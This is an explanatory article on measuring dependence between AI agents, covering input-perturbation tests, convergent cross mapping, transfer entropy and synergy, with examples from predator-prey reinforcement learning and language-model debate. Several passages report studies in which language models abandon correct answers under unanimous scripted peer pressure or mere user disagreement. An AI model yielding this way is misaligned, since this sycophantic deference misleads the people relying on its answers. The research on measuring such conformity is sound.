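# Measuring how much an AI agent depends on inputs from other agents

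## What it means for one agent to depend on another

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share an environment or a task. An agent is any program that takes in information and chooses what to do next, such as a simulated animal steering across a field or a language model answering a question. Agents usually receive information from one another, such as a position, a message or a proposed answer. They may use it or ignore it, and an observer may not be able to tell which. One agent depends on another to the extent that it would behave differently if it received different information from the other. Researchers measure this by changing that information and comparing what the agent does with and without the change.

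In one example, three predators chase one prey across a bounded flat field. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018), the prey has a top speed a quarter higher than any predator's and a third more acceleration, so a lone predator has great difficulty catching it. All three predators earn the same reward whenever one of them touches the prey. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) lists the six pairs of numbers each predator receives at each time step: its own velocity, its own position, the relative position of each of its two teammates, and the prey's velocity and relative position. A neural network turns these numbers into the predator's acceleration.

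The rule that turns what an agent receives into what it does is the agent's *policy*. Here the policy is the trained network. The predator whose behaviour is in question is the *receiver*, its teammates are its *peers*, and the numbers that give a teammate's position are that peer's *signal*. A signal in this sense need not be a message, and the peer need not have meant to send it. (Strictly, the prey is a peer too, since its position also reaches the receiver, but the interest usually lies in the teammates.)

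The same parts appear in multi-agent debate, where language models read each other's answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which three copies of one model first answer a question separately. In each later round, every copy receives the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' responses before answering again. Here the policy is the language model together with the procedure that picks its words, and the signals are the other two responses.

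### Two outputs of one policy

Dependence is a difference between two outputs of the same policy, one with the peer's signal intact and one with it changed:

D = distance(π(o, s), π(o, s′))

The receiver's policy is π. Its own input, o, is everything it receives except the signal being tested. For example, if a predator has two teammates and the test concerns one of them, the other's position is part of o. The signal the receiver actually received is s, and a *perturbation* is a deliberate change to s that produces the changed signal, s′. "Distance" is any rule that expresses the difference between two outputs as a single number, with zero for identical outputs.

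Suppose a predator accelerates by (0.8, 0.2) when its teammate is on its left, and by (0.5, 0.6) when the teammate is on its right and all other inputs are the same. The straight-line distance between the two accelerations is √(0.3² + 0.4²), so D is 0.5. For a language model, the output can be a probability for each possible answer. If a peer's response moves the receiver from 70% on option A and 30% on option B to 40% and 60%, D can be the 0.3 of probability that moved from A to B. A cruder distance records only whether the final answer changed.

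Both outputs must come from the same policy. Teams trained with and without a communication channel learn different policies, so a difference between the teams could have many causes. Everything except the input being tested must also stay fixed. Zaroukian and colleagues change only the numbers that tell a predator where a teammate is, which they describe as making it "hallucinate" the teammate's position. They don't change the teammate's actual position. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) sets the same condition for language models. The receiver's context, weights, prompt template and method of choosing words must stay the same, and the message under test must be the only path between the agents that changes. The models in that paper pass internal numerical states to one another instead of text, but the condition does not depend on this.

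Counting how many answers change after the models in a debate see their peers' responses does not meet this standard, because models also change their answers without seeing those responses. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this before-and-after comparison with five copies of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about which the copies had disagreed. When asked for a second look with no peer responses shown, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Dependence should therefore be measured by comparing two second answers, one given with the peers' responses in view and one without.

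D is also specific to one situation and one change. A predator might ignore a distant teammate but swerve to avoid a nearby one. A peer might have no effect on a model's answer when the model is confident, but sway it on a harder question. To describe a receiver's dependence in general, one has to average D over many situations and state which changes were made.

### Information, reaction, improvement, justification

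"The agents use each other's information" can mean that a peer's signal carries information, that the receiver reacts to the signal, that the reaction improves the result, or that the reaction is justified. Each of these claims can be true while the next one is false, and D measures only the receiver's reaction.

An agent can receive an informative signal without reacting to it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on small games in which each agent could send the other a symbol before both chose an action. The payoffs changed every round. The agents learned to send symbols that predicted their own next action, which looked very much like communication. But when the researchers varied the symbol, the other agent hardly responded. Their measure of influence was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89% of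 test games with two actions per agent, and in 99.9% of those with eight. The symbols seem to have been redundant, because both agents could see the payoffs and predict each other's actions about as well from those. Similarly, in the chase, a teammate closing in from the left is a clue that the prey will break right, but a predator programmed to accelerate straight at the prey doesn't use it.

An agent can react to its peers without improving the result. When Hao and colleagues showed their models the peers' full reasoning, about 51% of the answers on disputed questions changed, compared with 37% when the models saw no peers. The majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, because peer reasoning turned 107 majority answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. Individual models did get somewhat more accurate on the disputed questions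 (46% against 42%), but showing them peer reasoning used 57% more text.

An agent can become more accurate by following other agents even if it can't tell when they are right, so improvement alone doesn't show that its reliance on them is justified. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 language models by having them answer questions alone, then again after reading that several peers unanimously gave a different answer. The researchers wrote the peers' answers themselves. Models that had been wrong could improve by switching when the peers' answer was correct. When it was wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71.0% on short factual questions, mostly for the answer the peers gave. The strongest prompt from earlier work for resisting this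 pressure made the models more stubborn but no more discerning. It helped them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on the multiple-choice test, but they also accepted 15.3 points fewer of the corrections they would otherwise have accepted.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test of whether a model's reaction to a message is justified, although the messages come from a user rather than another agent. A model yields without support if it starts out right and gives up its answer when the user merely disagrees. It updates rationally if it starts out wrong and corrects itself after reading relevant evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to mere disagreement 70.5% of the time and corrected itself on evidence 60.7% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the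 figures were 17.1% and 53.7%. The models differed much more in how often they yielded to disagreement than in how often they corrected themselves on evidence, and a single count of changed answers would have hidden this.

However, a bare assertion is some evidence if whoever makes it is usually right, and people often defer to one another on that basis. Hussain and Nielbo's models had no way to detect that a researcher had scripted their peers. Whether deference is justified depends on what the receiving agent has reason to believe about its peers, so a difference between two outputs is not enough to determine it.

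The score also cannot show why a model adopted a peer's answer. Batra and colleagues point out that a model which adopts a correct peer's answer earns the same mark as one which defers to a confident peer that happens to be correct. Models can also agree on the right answer for bad reasons. In a medical example from *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026), three language models correctly agree that atropine is the first treatment for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but they explain the choice by three mutually exclusive drug mechanisms, so at most one explanation can be right. A fourth model that switched to atropine because of a wrong explanation would have improved its answer for a bad reason.

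These kinds of dependence don't form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. A justified reaction can make the result worse, since good evidence sometimes misleads. A receiver can also react to a signal that contains no information about its task. Zhang and Emu gave one small model messages that its partner had produced while working on a different arithmetic problem. The model's accuracy was about six percentage points lower than with no message.

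### Positive signalling and positive listening

Research on emergent communication studies agents that develop their own way of communicating during training. Lowe and colleagues use the field's standard terms for information and reaction, which are positive signalling and positive listening.

Write M for the whole sequence of messages an agent sends during a run, O for the sequence of its observations and A for the sequence of its actions. The agent shows *positive signalling* if M is statistically dependent on O or on A, which means that

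P(M, O) ≠ P(M)P(O) or P(M, A) ≠ P(M)P(A).

This definition means that someone who knew the messages could better guess what the agent had observed or done. It does not mention a receiver. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of the field, notes that the receiver could be ignoring the messages however informative they are.

An agent with policy π shows *positive listening* if another agent can produce at least one message m for which

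‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖_τ > 0.

Here o is the receiver's observation and **0** is an all-zero message, which stands in for silence. The bars with the subscript τ denote a distance between expected trajectories, meaning the courses of behaviour the policy would follow in the two cases. This is D with silence as the changed signal and a distance that covers the whole expected run, not just the next action.

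Lowe and colleagues rightly call their own definitions "very loose". An agent meets the definition of positive listening if even one message shifts its behavior by any amount. A neural network that takes a peer's message as input will almost always give it some weight, and only weights of exactly zero guarantee that the message has no effect. In the games with redrawn payoffs, the weights on the messages were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, even though the messages changed almost nothing. The definition also doesn't distinguish a predator that changes its acceleration by a thousandth when its teammate moves from one that turns around. Because almost every agent listens a little, a useful measure has to capture how much it listens.

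### What the number is for

One reason to measure dependence is to learn whether the agents in a team adjust to each other, which their reward doesn't show. Barton and colleagues' trained predators earned far more reward than predators that simply ran at the prey, but showed hardly any influence on one another. If three agents act independently, replacing one with a person or a different machine should matter much less than it would in a group whose members adjust to each other.

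For language models the pressing issue is often how much their agreement is worth as evidence. Three independent opinions that coincide are good evidence, and one opinion copied twice is still one opinion. Batra and colleagues put a figure on this by asking how strongly the agents' correctness goes together. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents being right, three agents carry the weight of

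3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters, which is three when their errors are unrelated and one when they always succeed or fail together. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the three of them worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Copies that reconsidered for twelve rounds without reading each other were worth between 1.70 and 2.10. So some of the lost independence has nothing to do with communication (copies of one model presumably share many of its mistakes), and the gap between the two conditions is the part that reading peers accounts for.

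Dependence also affects how far one agent's error can spread. In the 95 failed runs studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an error typically showed five recorded steps after it entered. Often, one agent formed a mistaken belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. If each agent in a chain of three passes on half of the distortion it receives, an eighth of the original remains at the end; if each increases the distortion by a fifth, it grows by nearly three quarters. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version of this calculation. It compares runs with and without an injected error, estimates how strongly each agent's output shifts when its input does, and combines those estimates along the routes by which the agents pass on their work. Across three language models and six ways of organising the agents, the predicted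 effect on the final answer had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effect, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The routes matter as much as the individual agents, because an agent that accepts every error it receives does little harm if nobody uses its output.

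## Why task scores and correlations do not show dependence

Testing dependence by changing an agent's input requires access to the agent and extra runs. People may instead infer dependence from the team's score and the record of what its members did, because these usually exist already. Barton and colleagues' experiment with three predators and a faster prey shows how inferring dependence from the score can lead to a wrong conclusion.

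The experiment compared three kinds of predator, all chasing a prey that had learned to flee. "Chasers" accelerate straight at the prey as hard as they can. Their rule has no input about teammates, so they cannot coordinate. "Springs" also head for the prey, but simulated spring forces act between them, so each one's movement depends on where the others are. The third kind learned its behaviour with MADDPG, a 2017 algorithm that trains two networks for each agent, an actor that picks its actions and a critic that estimates how much reward they will bring. The critic sees the states and actions of all the agents, but only the actor is needed after training.

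After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded ten test episodes of 2,000 time steps for each kind of predator. The mean reward was 1.85 for the Chasers, 4.29 for the Springs and 13.70 for the trained predators. (The paper labels these figures log-scaled, but it also describes the trained predators' advantage as roughly tenfold, which fits better if they are plain numbers.)

Ranking the predators by their influence on one another gives a different order from ranking them by reward. The Springs influenced each other strongly. The trained predators influenced each other barely more than the Chasers, whose influence was indistinguishable from zero. So the team whose members depended on each other most earned less than a third of the reward of a team whose members hardly depended on each other.

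A team could score well like this in several ways. A predator might simply be a better hunter, for example by aiming ahead of the prey. Training could also leave the predators with complementary habits, such as each guarding a different part of the field. That team would be coordinated in a sense, but no member would be reacting to another during the chase.

### Reconstructing one path from another

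Correlation is the simplest measure to compute from a record of the agents' movements, but like the task score, it doesn't reliably show dependence. It can be near zero when agents affect each other and high when they don't. In *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) simulated two populations that affected each other at every step. Over 1,000 steps the correlation between them was 0.005, because they rose and fell together for a while, then moved in opposite directions, then showed no pattern. Two Chasers closing in on the same prey, however, will move alike even if neither uses the other's position.

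Barton and colleagues therefore used convergent cross mapping, which Sugihara and colleagues had developed for ecology. It works backwards from effect to cause. If a teammate's movements affect the receiver's, the receiver's path contains traces of the teammate's path, so one can partly reconstruct where the teammate had been from the receiver's path alone. In the same way, because weather affects fish numbers, one can use fish numbers to estimate the weather, but not the reverse.

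The procedure, which Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, set out in detail, goes as follows for a teammate X and a receiver Y:

1. Describe each moment of the receiver's record by a short run of recent values, such as y(t), y(t−1) and y(t−2).
2. To estimate where the teammate was at step 500, search the record for the moments whose runs most resemble the receiver's run at step 500.
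3. Look up where the teammate was at those moments and average the positions, giving the closest matches the most weight.
4. Repeat this for many moments and correlate the estimated positions with the true ones. This correlation is the cross-map skill.
5. Repeat everything with a longer stretch of record to search. If X influences Y, more data means closer matches, so the skill should rise and then level off. This rise is the "convergence" in the method's name.

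The justification is Takens' theorem. In a deterministic system, successive values of one variable can be enough to reconstruct the state of the whole system, including whatever drives that variable.

Sugihara and colleagues hoped that convergence would also distinguish influence from a shared cause. They simulated two fish populations that never interacted but lived in the same changing environment. The populations were correlated, but the cross-map skill did not converge. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise and its detection* (2025) explains why. Each population's record can reveal the state of the environment, but that state doesn't normally determine the other population, which has its own dynamics. The exception is a population that follows the environment so closely that the environment's state determines it.

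Two Chasers pursuing the same prey come close to this exception, because each Chaser's acceleration depends only on the direction of the prey. One Chaser's path may then reveal the prey's path, and through it the other Chaser's path. In that case, the method reports influence between two Chasers that have no connection.

In *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, Cobey and Baskerville (2016) produced this failure by simulating two strains of a disease with seasonal transmission. When strain 2 had no effect on strain 1, the convergence test still detected an effect every time, even with 1,000 years of error-free monthly data. Ye and colleagues had proposed also checking whether the receiver's record recovers the other agent's past better than that agent's future, as it should if the influence is real. This check removed many of the false alarms.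 But with a century of monthly data, it still found influence between two identical strains that did not affect each other in 5% to 24% of simulations, depending on how much of their random variation they shared.

### A teammate that ignores the prey

Barton and colleagues knew that the shared prey could mislead them, so during testing they made one predator follow the motion of a double pendulum instead of hunting. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and it swings irregularly. The modified predator no longer reacted to the prey, so the prey could not be a common cause of its movements and its teammates'. If the pendulum's motion showed up in the teammates' paths, it had to come from the modified predator.

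The analysis still used records, but this was an intervention because the experimenters had set one agent's behaviour. That agent, the pendulum predator, could still have influenced the other predators indirectly if the prey dodged it and they followed the prey. The Chasers would have picked up influence in the same way, and their score stayed near zero, which suggests that the indirect effect was small. Cross-map skill rose clearly with record length for the Springs, but so slightly for the trained predators that the researchers drew no strong conclusion from it.

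Every test of dependence needs one agent known to depend on its peers and another known not to. Without the Springs, the trained predators' low score could have meant that the method could not detect influence in this task. The Chasers showed how large a score the prey, the walls and chance would produce on their own. Whether such an agent depends on its peers has to be known from how it was built, since its behaviour is what the test is supposed to interpret. The Springs were a fairly easy case, though, because the forces between them acted all the time. The method might still miss a predator that reacts to a teammate only at close range.

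The finding about the trained predators is now mostly of historical interest. It concerns one algorithm in one task, with ten test episodes for each kind of predator, and it doesn't show that trained teams in general ignore each other. The trained predators had also presumably never met a teammate that swung about like a pendulum, and may have reacted to it less than to a normal one. (In Zaroukian and colleagues' later method, the teammate keeps hunting.)

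In a follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) proposed adding the cross-mapping score to what agents learn to maximise. They expected that maximising the score would make the agents oscillate together and neglect the task. Another possible risk is that agents could raise the score just by tracking their shared prey more closely.

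### Predicting the receiver's next move

Transfer entropy is a more widely used measure of influence from records. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it to measure how much one process's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what the second process's own past already reveals. For a teammate Y and a receiver X, the simplest version, as given in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), is

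T(Y→X) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the bar means "given". Suppose a receiver turns left or right equally often and its own last move doesn't help predict its next one. The first term is then 1 bit. If the teammate's last move predicts the receiver's next one 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and the transfer entropy is about 0.53 bits. Unlike a correlation, transfer entropy can differ between the two directions.

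A teammate's behavior can predict the receiver's even if the receiver ignores the teammate. Imagine a prey that darts left or right at random at every step. Predator A copies each move one step later, and predator B copies it two steps later. A's latest move is then always the same as B's next move, so the transfer entropy from A to B is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two moves, even though B watches only the prey.

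Now suppose that B ignores the prey and copies A one step later. The records of the prey, A and B are the same as before, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two cases. But if an experimenter makes A move the wrong way once, B will follow only in the second case. The same ambiguity affects instantaneous coordination, a score for how closely one agent's message is associated with another's next action.

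The usual precaution is to condition on the common cause, here by adding the prey's past moves to both terms of the formula. In this example, the transfer entropy then falls to zero whether B follows the prey or copies A. Conditioning can therefore hide real dependence as well as remove false dependence. Real agents sometimes make mistakes, which helps somewhat in telling the two cases apart. If B repeats A's mistake, B is probably watching A. But an observer has to wait for such mistakes and assume that nothing unseen caused both.

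Conditioning on a common cause also requires a record of it. Cliff, Lizier and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Long-Range Interactions and Coherent Structure in Multi-Agent Dynamics*, measured transfer entropy between players in simulated robot football and always conditioned on the ball. They call the result a player's "responsiveness" to another, but they note that it measures prediction and needs no communication channel. A tactical plan given to both players would not be in the data. Schreiber had the same difficulty with a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing. He found that transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than the reverse, but acknowledged that both might be responding to some external trigger.

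The effect of a common cause can be hard to remove even when the cause is recorded perfectly. Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, simulated two respiratory viruses that shared a seasonal rhythm, so they knew whether each affected the other. When neither did, transfer entropy still indicated an effect about two thirds of the time, even though the researchers had supplied the exact strength of the seasonal rhythm. Convergent cross mapping did equally badly, and it often gave larger scores to weaker interactions, so it is a poor measure of dependence. Weekly case counts are noisier than the recorded positions of simulated predators, so the error rates may not be the same for both. But cross mapping also failed on Cobey and Baskerville's data, which had no measurement error.

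*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) applies these measures to text, using language models to estimate how much the meaning of one speaker's words helps predict another's. When the speakers are themselves language models, the question they are both answering is a common cause of what they say. Their training is another, since copies of one model often agree without any contact.

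### Information that only a pair provides

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, raise a different objection: transfer entropy can attribute information to one source when it doesn't belong to that source alone. Consider a receiver that turns left if its own last move matched its teammate's, and right otherwise. If the moves are random, neither move alone predicts the next turn, but together they determine it. Transfer entropy attributes the whole bit to the teammate. This does no harm when measuring dependence, since changing the teammate's move would change the receiver's next one. But it does show that some information exists only in combinations of agents.

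Information decomposition tries to separate out this part. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

The left side is all the information that the sources X₁ and X₂ provide about the target T. U₁ is the information that only X₁ provides, and U₂ is the information that only X₂ provides. R is the redundant information, which either source provides on its own, and S is the *synergy*, which the sources provide only together. In the example above, all the information is synergy.

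*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this to groups of ten language-model agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents never see each other's guesses or learn how many others there are. After each round they all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". If the target is 205 and all ten guess the same number, their total can be 200 or 210 but not 205, so they have to guess differently to win. Riedl measured how well two agents' current guesses predicted the pair's next guesses, and how much of that prediction was synergy.

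The shared feedback is an obvious common cause that pushes every agent's next guess in the same direction. Riedl's first safeguard was to shuffle the records and recompute the synergy to see how much would appear by chance. (Shuffling can give misleading results if the agents' behaviour drifts over time. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that learn.) The second safeguard was a simulated group in which each agent halved its remaining search range after each round of feedback, without considering the other agents. These simulated agents serve the same purpose as the Chasers, but the study has no counterpart to the Springs.

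Riedl also randomly assigned groups of GPT-4.1 agents to three sets of instructions, with 200 groups in each condition. In the first condition, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and instructions to think about what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly, so here too the task score couldn't distinguish between the conditions.

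The synergy results depended heavily on the baseline. With shuffled records as the baseline, synergy was significant in 37% of the groups with plain instructions, 44% of those with personas, and 18% of those told to think about others. In an analysis that sorted guesses into three levels and subtracted what the independent searchers would do, only the groups told to think about others still had significant synergy (p = 0.025). A simpler correction for trends over time, applied to the same three levels, gave the opposite result, with significant synergy only in the other two conditions. A separate measure suggests that telling agents to think about others did make a difference. Three agents' guesses taken together helped to predict the group's next error only in the groups given that instruction, and the evidence there was very strong.

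Riedl assigned the instructions at random, so it is reasonable to say that they caused this difference, which records alone could not establish. But all ten agents received the instructions, which makes the instructions a common cause. They could have changed how each agent reacts to "too high" without making any agent more sensitive to what another one did. One agent explained that its guess of 8 would cover the lower part of the range if someone else picked 9 or 10. It had no way to see its real teammates, so it was adjusting to imagined ones. Riedl does not treat synergy as evidence of which agent influenced which.

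Measuring dependence in this game requires replacing one agent's guess and checking whether the others' next guesses change. They can change only if the replacement alters the feedback, which a single guess does only when the group's total is already close to the target. In most rounds, the other nine agents would receive the same input as before.

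## Changing where an agent thinks its teammates are

Unlike the agents in Riedl's guessing game, a predator in the chase receives its teammates' positions at every time step, so an experimenter can alter the positions it receives in any situation. Asher and colleagues introduced a test based on this in 2019 and called it *state-space perturbation*. The "state space" is the list of numbers that a network receives. Fernandez and colleagues applied the test to a second task in 2021, and Zaroukian and colleagues, including Asher and Fernandez, later described the full procedure.

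This work comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, which had practical reasons not to rely on scores. *Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandez, Asher and colleagues, 2021) criticizes how often people call agents coordinated merely because they succeeded at a cooperative task. It warns that agents that have only learned to do well at one mission could fail disastrously when the mission changes.

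### From a recorded run to thirty altered inputs

The test starts with a trained team whose networks no longer change. As a baseline, the researchers record every agent's inputs, accelerations and velocities at each time step while the team plays.

To choose how far to displace a teammate, they then sort the horizontal and vertical distances between all pairs of agents over the whole baseline and take the values 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the way along (the 0.3 to 0.7 quantiles). The distances are signed, since a teammate may be to the left or to the right, so the lower quantiles are negative, the upper ones are positive and the middle one is about zero. In the 2021 study, the five offsets were roughly −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, in an arena two units wide and two units high.

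Next, the researchers add one offset to a teammate's relative position in the receiver's input, on the horizontal axis, the vertical axis or both. Suppose predator A is at (0.2, −0.1) and its teammate B is 0.6 to the right and 0.3 above, at (0.8, 0.2). With an offset of −0.3 on the horizontal axis, B appears at (0.5, 0.2) in A's input. An offset of +0.3 would put B at 1.1 on that axis, so the researchers drop this case because the arena ends at 1. An offset of +0.3 on the vertical axis is allowed, since it puts B at (0.8, 0.5).

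Each predator has two teammates, and each teammate gets five offsets for each of three choices of axis. That makes 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 altered inputs per predator at each recorded time step, before any cases drop out. Six of the 30 use the middle offset, which is close to zero, so they mainly confirm that a nearly unchanged input gives a nearly unchanged output.

For each altered input, the researchers run the receiver's network once and read off its acceleration. They convert this to a velocity, which is usually easier to interpret:

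perturbed velocity at step i = baseline velocity at step i − 1 + perturbed acceleration at step i

The simulator also applies damping and a speed limit. The previous velocity always comes from the baseline, and the game doesn't continue from the altered step. The test therefore measures a *one-step response*, meaning what A would do at this moment if its input put B somewhere else. It doesn't measure whether the altered input would lead the team to catch fewer prey.

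The response is a percentage, calculated separately for the horizontal and vertical parts of the velocity:

percent change = 100 × (baseline velocity − perturbed velocity) / baseline velocity

The value is positive if this part of the velocity shrank or reversed, and negative if it grew. The researchers average the two percentages at each time step. Then, for each pair of agents and each offset, they take the median or mean over all time steps, episodes and choices of axis.

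Plotting these figures against the offsets gives a *coordination profile*. If A ignores B, the profile is flat at zero. If A reacts to B, it should be near zero at the middle offset and move away from zero on either side. A second picture, the *link-node diagram*, draws the agents as circles and labels the arrows between them with a ratio:

impact of A on B = B's response when A is displaced / A's response when B is displaced

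Each response in the ratio is a sum over the five offsets.

### Percentages that cancel or explode

Averaging the percentages can hide a clear reaction. Suppose a predator's velocity is (0.40, −0.20) at baseline and (0.30, −0.25) after the perturbation. The horizontal part shrinks by a quarter, which counts as +25%, and the vertical part grows in magnitude by a quarter, which counts as −25%. The average is zero, although the predator changed both its speed and its direction.

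Treating the change in velocity as a single vector and dividing its length by the baseline speed gives a better measure. The velocity changed by (−0.10, −0.05), which has a length of about 0.112. The baseline speed is about 0.447, so the response is 25%. The table compares the two calculations for this example and three others.

| Baseline velocity | Perturbed velocity | Horizontal change | Vertical change | Average of the two | Length of change ÷ baseline speed |
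|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, −0.20) | (0.30, −0.25) | +25% | −25% | 0% | 25% |
| (0.707, 0.707) | (0.574, 0.819) | +19% | −16% | +1.5% | 17% |
| (0.985, 0.174) | (0.940, 0.342) | +5% | −97% | −46% | 17% |
| (0.01, 0.40) | (0.03, 0.40) | −200% | 0% | −100% | 5% |

In the second and third rows, the predator makes the same ten-degree turn at the same speed. The average is 1.5% when the predator was heading diagonally across the arena before the turn, and −46% when it was heading almost straight along one wall. A turn often decreases one component of the velocity and increases the other, and these changes can offset each other in the average, so the method is especially prone to missing turns. This is a serious weakness in a test of coordination, because a predator has to turn to cut off the prey's escape.

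Positive and negative values can cancel again when the researchers combine time steps. If a displaced teammate makes the receiver speed up half the time and slow down half the time, the median may be close to zero. The 2019 study plotted the absolute value of the median, but taking the absolute value after the median doesn't undo the cancellation. Lengths don't cancel this way because they are never negative.

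The last row of the table shows what happens when part of the baseline velocity is close to zero. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as −200%, while the same change of 0.02 from a baseline of 0.40 would count as −5%. Zaroukian and colleagues know about these extreme values, which tend to occur when a predator reverses direction along one axis. They suggest removing outliers, for example any value more than three median absolute deviations from the median. (The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a value from the median.)

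This rule removes many of the inflated percentages, but it can also remove real reactions. Suppose a predator changes its velocity by between 0% and 2% at 90 time steps out of 100, and by 40% at the other ten, when its teammate is close. The median is about 1%, so the rule deletes all ten large responses and the mean falls from 4.9% to 1%. Influence may well be this uneven in practice. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents to influence one another through messages, and found that an agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

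A better remedy is to divide the length of the change by a fixed number, such as the predator's top speed or its average speed over the baseline. Dividing by the speed at the same time step gives very large percentages when the predator is nearly still. A fixed number avoids this, so no values need to be deleted. A report could then give the median and the 95th percentile, which would reveal a predator that reacts rarely but strongly.

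Converting accelerations to velocities causes a subtler distortion. In OpenRL, a software package that includes a version of this simulator, a new velocity consists of most of the old velocity plus a contribution from the force on the agent. The old velocity is the same in both conditions, so it dilutes the response. Suppose a predator would normally accelerate and gain 0.1 in speed, but displacing a teammate makes it brake and lose 0.1. If it carries over a speed of 0.9, it ends up at 0.8 instead of 1.0, a change of 20%. If it carries over 0.2, it ends up at 0.1 instead of 0.3, a change of 67%, even though the network's decision is the same as in the first case. The speed limit can even hide a response entirely, if a weak push and a strong one would both take the predator to its top speed in the same direction.

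Comparing the accelerations directly avoids this problem, since the policy produces them. Some agents have no continuous acceleration to compare. In Farama's *Simple Tag*, a widely available version of the chase, each agent either stays put or moves in one of four directions, so the natural comparison is between the probabilities of these five actions with and without the teammate displaced.

The ratios in the link-node diagram also hide the size of the influence. If B changes its velocity by 2% when A is displaced, and A changes its own by 1% when B is displaced, A's impact on B is 2. It is also 2 if the responses are 40% and 20%. The two diagrams look the same, although the first pair of agents nearly ignore each other. The ratio also becomes very large when A hardly reacts to B, even if B reacts only weakly to A. Labelling each arrow with the response itself would solve both problems.

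### Which moments and directions the test covers

Dropping cases outside the arena changes which time steps are averaged. A horizontal offset of +0.3 excludes time steps when the teammate is in the rightmost part of the arena, and an offset of −0.3 excludes those when it is in the leftmost part. The two ends of a profile are therefore averages over partly different situations, so a lopsided profile does not necessarily mean that the receiver reacts more to displacement in one direction.

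The loss could be substantial, because much of the chase may take place near the walls. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022) studied a chase with the same kind of arena and training. When the prey faced the pursuers it had trained with, it circled at an average distance of 0.75 to 0.85 units from the centre, and the walls are 1 unit from the centre at their nearest points. The pursuers were presumably often near the walls too. Using only the time steps at which every offset is valid would make the points on the profile comparable, because they would all cover the same moments, but it would leave out even more of the play near the walls. *Simple Tag* places two obstacles in the arena by default, so a filter would also have to reject positions inside an obstacle.

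The choice of axes also leaves some directions untested. When the researchers displace a teammate on both axes, they add the same number to each, so the teammate moves up and to the right or down and to the left, but never up and to the left. This combined displacement is about 1.4 times as long as a displacement on one axis, yet the profile reports both under the same offset. Moving the teammate a fixed distance in eight evenly spaced directions would treat all directions alike and keep distance separate from direction.

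Choosing directions by their meaning in the game, such as towards or away from the prey, may be even more informative. If a predator guards against the prey's escape, its actions should depend on which side of the prey its teammate is on, but may not depend on where the teammate is relative to the walls.

### What the predators and the reconnaissance agents did

The 2019 study tested three predators chasing one prey. It plotted six lines, one for each predator's response to each of its teammates, and drew a link-node diagram of their relative impact. In the 2021 study, two reconnaissance agents tried to enter a region guarded by a turret before the turret could hit them. That study plotted each agent's mean response to a displaced partner instead of the median. Both studies trained their agents with MADDPG, the algorithm that Barton and colleagues used.

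Zaroukian and colleagues conclude that the method can quantify coordination in both tasks. They plot the results but do not state in the text how large the responses were. Sharma and colleagues, from the same laboratory, cite the two studies as evidence that teammates "significantly influenced" each agent's actions.

Almost every agent responds at least a little to its teammates, so it is not very surprising that these agents did. The important result is the size of the response, which is affected by the faults in the percentages. The write-up also mentions no control such as Barton and colleagues' Chasers, which should show no response.

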